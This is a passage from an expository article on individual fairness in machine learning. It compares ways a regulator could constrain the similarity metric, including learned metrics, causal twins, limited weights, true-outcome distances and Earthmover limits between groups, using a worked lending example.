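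FACE and EXPLORE were both tested in 2020 on embeddings of single words. The words treated as comparable were 1,200 popular baby names from New York City, since a program that screens CVs should treat all names alike. Ten standard tests then measured whether one set of words lies closer than another to, for example, pleasant words. Under ordinary distance, all ten associations were statistically significant. Three were harmless, such as flowers being more pleasant than insects, and both methods preserved them. The other seven reflected prejudice about race, sex or age. With EXPLORE, five of these were no longer statistically significant, and the same was true of FACE when it deleted 50 directions.

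No version removed the association of mathematics with male terms and the arts with female terms. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest adding gendered words to the comparable examples. So a learned metric ignores roughly the differences its examples cover.

In their other experiment, models predicted whether people earn more than $50,000. Training under a metric from EXPLORE lowered accuracy, averaged over the two income classes, from 82.9% to 79.4%. The largest gap between men's and women's true positive rates (the share of a class that the model identifies correctly) fell from 21.6 percentage points to 8.4. An existing method that used the same training procedure with a different metric reached 78.9% and 8.7 points, so most of the reduction in the gap did not depend on EXPLORE.

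### Twins in a causal model

Ana's record with only her group changed may not describe the person she would have been in that group. Benítez-Peña and colleagues define a counterfactual twin as identical in every non-sensitive characteristic. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) instead uses a causal model of how the protected attribute affects a person's other features, and requires that the attribute not be a cause of the prediction for any individual.

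Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, show how far the two kinds of twin can differ. In their example, being a man adds 1 unit to education and 1 to income, and each unit of education adds 2 to income. A man with education 1 and income 1 would have had education 0 and income −2 as a woman with the same talents. A metric that adds up the differences in education and income puts the two 4 units apart, but people count as similar only within 0.1. Ehyaei and colleagues require the metric to give such twins a distance of zero, and to give only a small distance for a small enough change in someone's other traits.

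This stricter rule can reject the postcode lender's metric. If belonging to Abe's group makes people less likely to live in a favoured district, Ana's causal twin may live elsewhere and get 0.50 instead of 0.90. The induced metric then puts Ana and her twin 0.40 apart, which the rule forbids. But the metric is admitted if the lender draws the causal model without an arrow from group to postcode.

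Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2023), in *Bridging Causality, Individual Fairness, and Adversarial Robustness*, show that without assumptions about the causal structure, neither observations nor experiments guarantee that one can learn the metric. Two causal models can fit the same records but imply different things about what Ana's twin would have been like, so data alone may not settle which metric is right. Ehyaei and colleagues object that FACE and EXPLORE assume the sensitive traits occupy a flat subspace of a known representation, with no stated connection to a causal model. Their own method learns from labels that mark pairs of people as close or distant, so someone must still supply the labels. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) also argues that individual fairness depends on assumptions about causal structure, although the definition of individual fairness doesn't mention them.

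The 2025 paper applies the causal metric to training. The model has to do well in the worst case, when people similar under the metric replace those in the data. The paper also bounds the error from estimating the causal model.

Even a correct causal model does not determine most distances. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that any metric of this kind compares only the background traits that remain after the protected attribute's influence is removed, but it can compare them in any continuous way. A lender that favours the least reliable borrowers in every group still treats causal twins alike, so the metric induced by its decisions can meet the rule.

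### Simple metrics with limited weights

A regulator could instead require a metric simple enough to read, such as the weighted metrics that Yeom and Fredrikson use. This excludes most induced metrics, because few models' output distances have that form. But the rule doesn't limit how large the distances can be, so the lender can submit a metric that has the required form and larger distances. The original lender could put a weight of 0.23 on capacity and 0.59 on group, with p = 1. Ana and Ben are then just over 0.60 apart, and all six pairs pass.

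Yeom and Fredrikson set no upper limit on the weights. With p = 1, multiplying every weight by 12 multiplies every distance by 12, so a family with no limit on its weights contains each metric at every scale.

Suppose the regulator rescales each feature to run from 0 to 1, fixes p at 1 and requires the weights to add up to at most 1. Two people can then be at distance 1 only if, on every feature with nonzero weight, one has the value 0 and the other has 1. Three people cannot all differ from one another in this way, so the discrete metric, which puts every two distinct people at distance 1, is impossible for three or more applicants. The limit on the weights also rules out a weight of 12 on capacity.

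The regulator has to fix p because a higher p brings back something like the discrete metric. Two people who are at opposite extremes on features carrying half the total weight, and who match on the rest, are 0.50 apart if p is 1, 0.71 if p is 2 and 0.93 if p is 10.

A simpler rule that no distance may exceed 1 would be useless, because the discrete metric satisfies it, and so does a metric that multiplies capacity differences by 20 and caps the results at 1.

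The limit on total weight controls the scale but does not stop a lender from copying its own model. In a linear model, the gap between the highest and lowest possible outputs equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. If the outputs are probabilities for every combination of features, that sum cannot exceed 1, so every such model passes under weights copied from its own coefficients. The postcode lender's weights add up to 0.90, and the openly discriminating lender passes with a weight of 0.80 on group. Forbidding any weight on group stops the openly discriminating lender but not the postcode lender.

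Metrics learned from people's comparisons also need a limit on scale. The method in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* uses only experts' judgments of which of two people is closer to a third, without the numerical distances that Ilvento's arbiter must state. It allows for mistakes by assuming that experts err more often when the two squared distances are nearly equal. If the squared distances differ by 0.5, an expert picks the closer person 62% of the time. Tripling every distance raises the difference to 4.5 and the rate to 99%. The method can therefore recover a scale, but that scale reflects how consistently the experts answer. A very consistent panel produces large distances, which make the test lenient unless the regulator rescales them.

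### Distances based on true outcomes

A regulator could compare people by their actual outcomes instead of weighing their features. Räz defines a version of this called absolute individual fairness. If two people have the same probability distribution over the true outcome, the model must give them the same distribution of predictions. This is individual fairness with distances of only 0 and 1. The metric d is 0 for two people whose true outcomes have the same distribution and 1 for any other pair, and D applies the same rule to the distributions of their predictions.

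Let capacity be the probability that an applicant repays. Ana and Abe both have a capacity of 0.80, so a model that gives them different chances fails. But the original four applicants all have different capacities, so they are at distance 1 from one another and every model passes on those four.

Räz proves that a model meets the condition exactly when it divides people no more finely than their true outcomes do. With rich features, this rules out very little. Räz argues that the division by true outcomes will usually be almost as fine as the features themselves, citing the Pitman-Koopman-Darmois theorem, which concerns how far data can be summarised without losing information. For repayment, this is fairly clear even without the theorem, since few people with detailed records will have exactly the same probability of repaying.

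The condition does not account for how large the differences are. A regulator can fix this by requiring each distance to be at most the gap between the two people's true probabilities. For lending, this upper limit is the capacity metric. Both sides of the inequality are then in units of probability, so there is no free scale factor. An induced metric stays within the limit only if its model is already fair under the capacity metric, so the limit excludes the discrete metric and the original lender's d_h. A model that passes can still have the faults that a good metric allows, such as rejecting everyone or reversing who benefits.

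This works only if someone can measure the true probabilities. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes the construct space, the traits that ought to determine a decision, from the observed space, the recorded features that stand in for those traits. In the paper's examples, an IQ score stands in for intelligence, and a family history of crime stands in for a person's own propensity to commit crime.

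They call the belief that the two spaces nearly match "what you see is what you get". If it is true, fairness measured on the records carries over to the real traits. Suppose that recorded distances are within 0.05 of the true ones, and that the model's output distances are within 0.05 of the recorded ones. Two people who are truly 0.05 apart then get outcomes at most 0.15 apart.

The belief is false if the records misrepresent one group. The biased credit bureau's scores keep the distances within each group correct, but a ceiling based on those scores would allow a gap of 0.35 between Ana's and Ben's chances. Friedler and colleagues call it structural bias when records distort the distances between groups much more than the distances within them. They cite the verbal section of the SAT, an American college admissions test, where research found that questions functioned differently for African-American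 students.

Recorded outcomes can have the same fault. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) warns that past discrimination may taint the "ground truth", so that relying on it perpetuates the discrimination. In the income experiment, Mukherjee and colleagues counted a man and a woman as comparable if both were in the same income bracket. If an employer underpaid a woman, that metric would match her with men in a lower bracket instead of men who do her job. A lender's records are also incomplete, because they show repayment only for people who got a loan.

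### The distance between groups

The remaining rule limits how far apart a metric may put two groups, as measured by the Earthmover distance. This is the smallest average distance that members of one group must be moved to make it coincide with the other. For two groups of two people each, we pair each person in the first group with a different person in the second, choosing the pairing with the smallest average distance.

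Dwork and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3.3 that if a model is fair under d, with D the statistical distance, the two groups' average chances of approval cannot differ by more than the Earthmover distance between the groups under d. The Earthmover distance comes from matching the two groups in the way that makes the average distance between matched people as small as possible. The model's outputs for each matched pair differ by no more than the distance between those two people, so the group averages differ by no more than the average matched distance. Dwork and colleagues also show, using linear programming duality, that some fair model reaches this limit if no distance exceeds 1. That condition ensures that the model's outputs fit between 0 and 1.

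| Matching | Average distance under capacity | Average distance under d_h |
|---|---|---|
| Ana with Ben, Dee with Cal | (0.05 + 0.05)/2 = 0.05 | (0.60 + 0.50)/2 = 0.55 |
| Ana with Cal, Dee with Ben | (0.50 + 0.40)/2 = 0.45 | (0.60 + 0.50)/2 = 0.55 |
| Earthmover distance | 0.05 | 0.55 |

Under the capacity metric, the disparity can be at most 0.05, which is the disparity of the competitor who follows capacity exactly. Under the original lender's induced metric, it can be as high as 0.55, which is the lender's own disparity, the gap between the two groups' average chances of 0.85 and 0.30. The Earthmover distance under d_h is never smaller than the model's own disparity, but it can be larger if the two groups' scores overlap, because some differences may then cancel out in the averages.

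Suppose the regulator sets a limit of 0.10. This limit excludes the original lender's induced metric, the openly discriminating lender's (0.80) and the discrete metric (1). It also excludes the capacity metric multiplied by any factor above 2, such as 12 (0.60). But the limit controls scale only if there is some distance between the groups to multiply. If Ben's capacity were 0.80 and Cal's 0.35, the groups would match exactly, and the distance between them would stay zero at any scale.

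Unfairness within groups also goes undetected. The lender who approves Ana and Cal with probability 0.90 and Ben and Dee with probability 0.10 induces a metric that puts Ana and Cal at distance zero from each other, and likewise Ben and Dee. The Earthmover distance between the groups is therefore zero, and the lender passes while carrying out the self-fulfilling prophecy. Unfairness to smaller groups can also go undetected, since Dwork and colleagues point out that parity for a group does not imply parity for its subsets.

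This rule brings group fairness into a definition meant to protect individuals, which some may object to, but Räz recommends combining the two kinds of fairness anyway. A limit on the metric also has a practical advantage over checking one model's averages. Once the regulator fixes a metric that meets the limit, every model that passes under it has a small disparity, including versions the lender trains later.

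A more serious objection is that groups may differ in ways that matter. Suppose Ben's capacity really were 0.45 and Cal's 0. The accurate metric would put the groups 0.35 apart and so violate the limit of 0.10.

Dwork and colleagues discuss such a case, in which a metric based on credit scores divides people into two clusters that are far apart. A minority makes up 10% of the population, and 90% of its members are in the low-score cluster, compared with 10% of everyone else. If the clusters are at distance 1, the Earthmover distance between the minority and everyone else is 0.80. A hostile lender could drive away most of its minority customers but few others by showing the low-score cluster an off-putting advertisement. If nearly the whole minority were in that cluster, however, requiring strict parity as well as the fairness condition would leave only trivial solutions, such as showing everybody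 the same mix of advertisements.

They suggest two solutions. The first replaces the metric with the closest one under which the groups are near each other. This would suit a regulator who believes that unequal access to resources has hidden people's potential, and therefore wants to compare the strongest members of one group with the strongest of the other. The second keeps the fairness condition within each group, imposes parity between the groups, and gives up the guarantee for pairs of people from different groups. It keeps violations between the groups small on average by matching people to others close to them.

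Friedler and colleagues call the assumption behind such a limit "we're all equal". It can mean that the groups have similar abilities, or that any differences come from circumstances, such as poor local schools, that nobody should be penalised for. The mathematics is the same either way, but a regulator would need different evidence to defend each claim.

### Which combinations work

The table applies each rule to the three degenerate metrics. "Limited weights" means p is 1, each feature runs from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to at most 1.

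| Rule | Excludes the induced metric? | Excludes the discrete metric? | Excludes a large scale factor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from the model | Yes | No | Only one chosen to fit the model |
| Zero distance between twins | Only if the model treats twins differently | Yes, but not a near copy | No |
| Weighted metrics, no limit | Often, but not larger substitutes | Not in effect, since large weights do the same | No |
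| Limited weights | Often, but not larger substitutes | Yes, for three or more people | Yes |
| Zero distance for equal true outcomes | Only if the model separates such people | Only if such people exist | No |
| Distance at most the gap in true outcomes | Yes, if the model exceeds that gap for any pair | Yes | Yes |
| Limit on the distance between groups | Only if the model puts the groups too far apart | Yes | Only if the groups differ under the metric |

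Independence combined with limited weights excludes all three. The gap in true outcomes also excludes them, without any other rule, for every model that is unfair by that standard. But a regulator who can measure that gap already has a good metric and can test lenders against it directly. If the measurements come from the lender's own records, the regulator also needs the independence rule.

A lender could still certify random decisions with a metric that sets zero distance between twins and limits the distance between groups. The lender could assign a random chance of approval to each combination of features other than group and keep it fixed. Twins would get the same chance, and in a large population with varied features the two groups' scores would have nearly the same distribution. The metric induced by these scores would therefore meet both rules.
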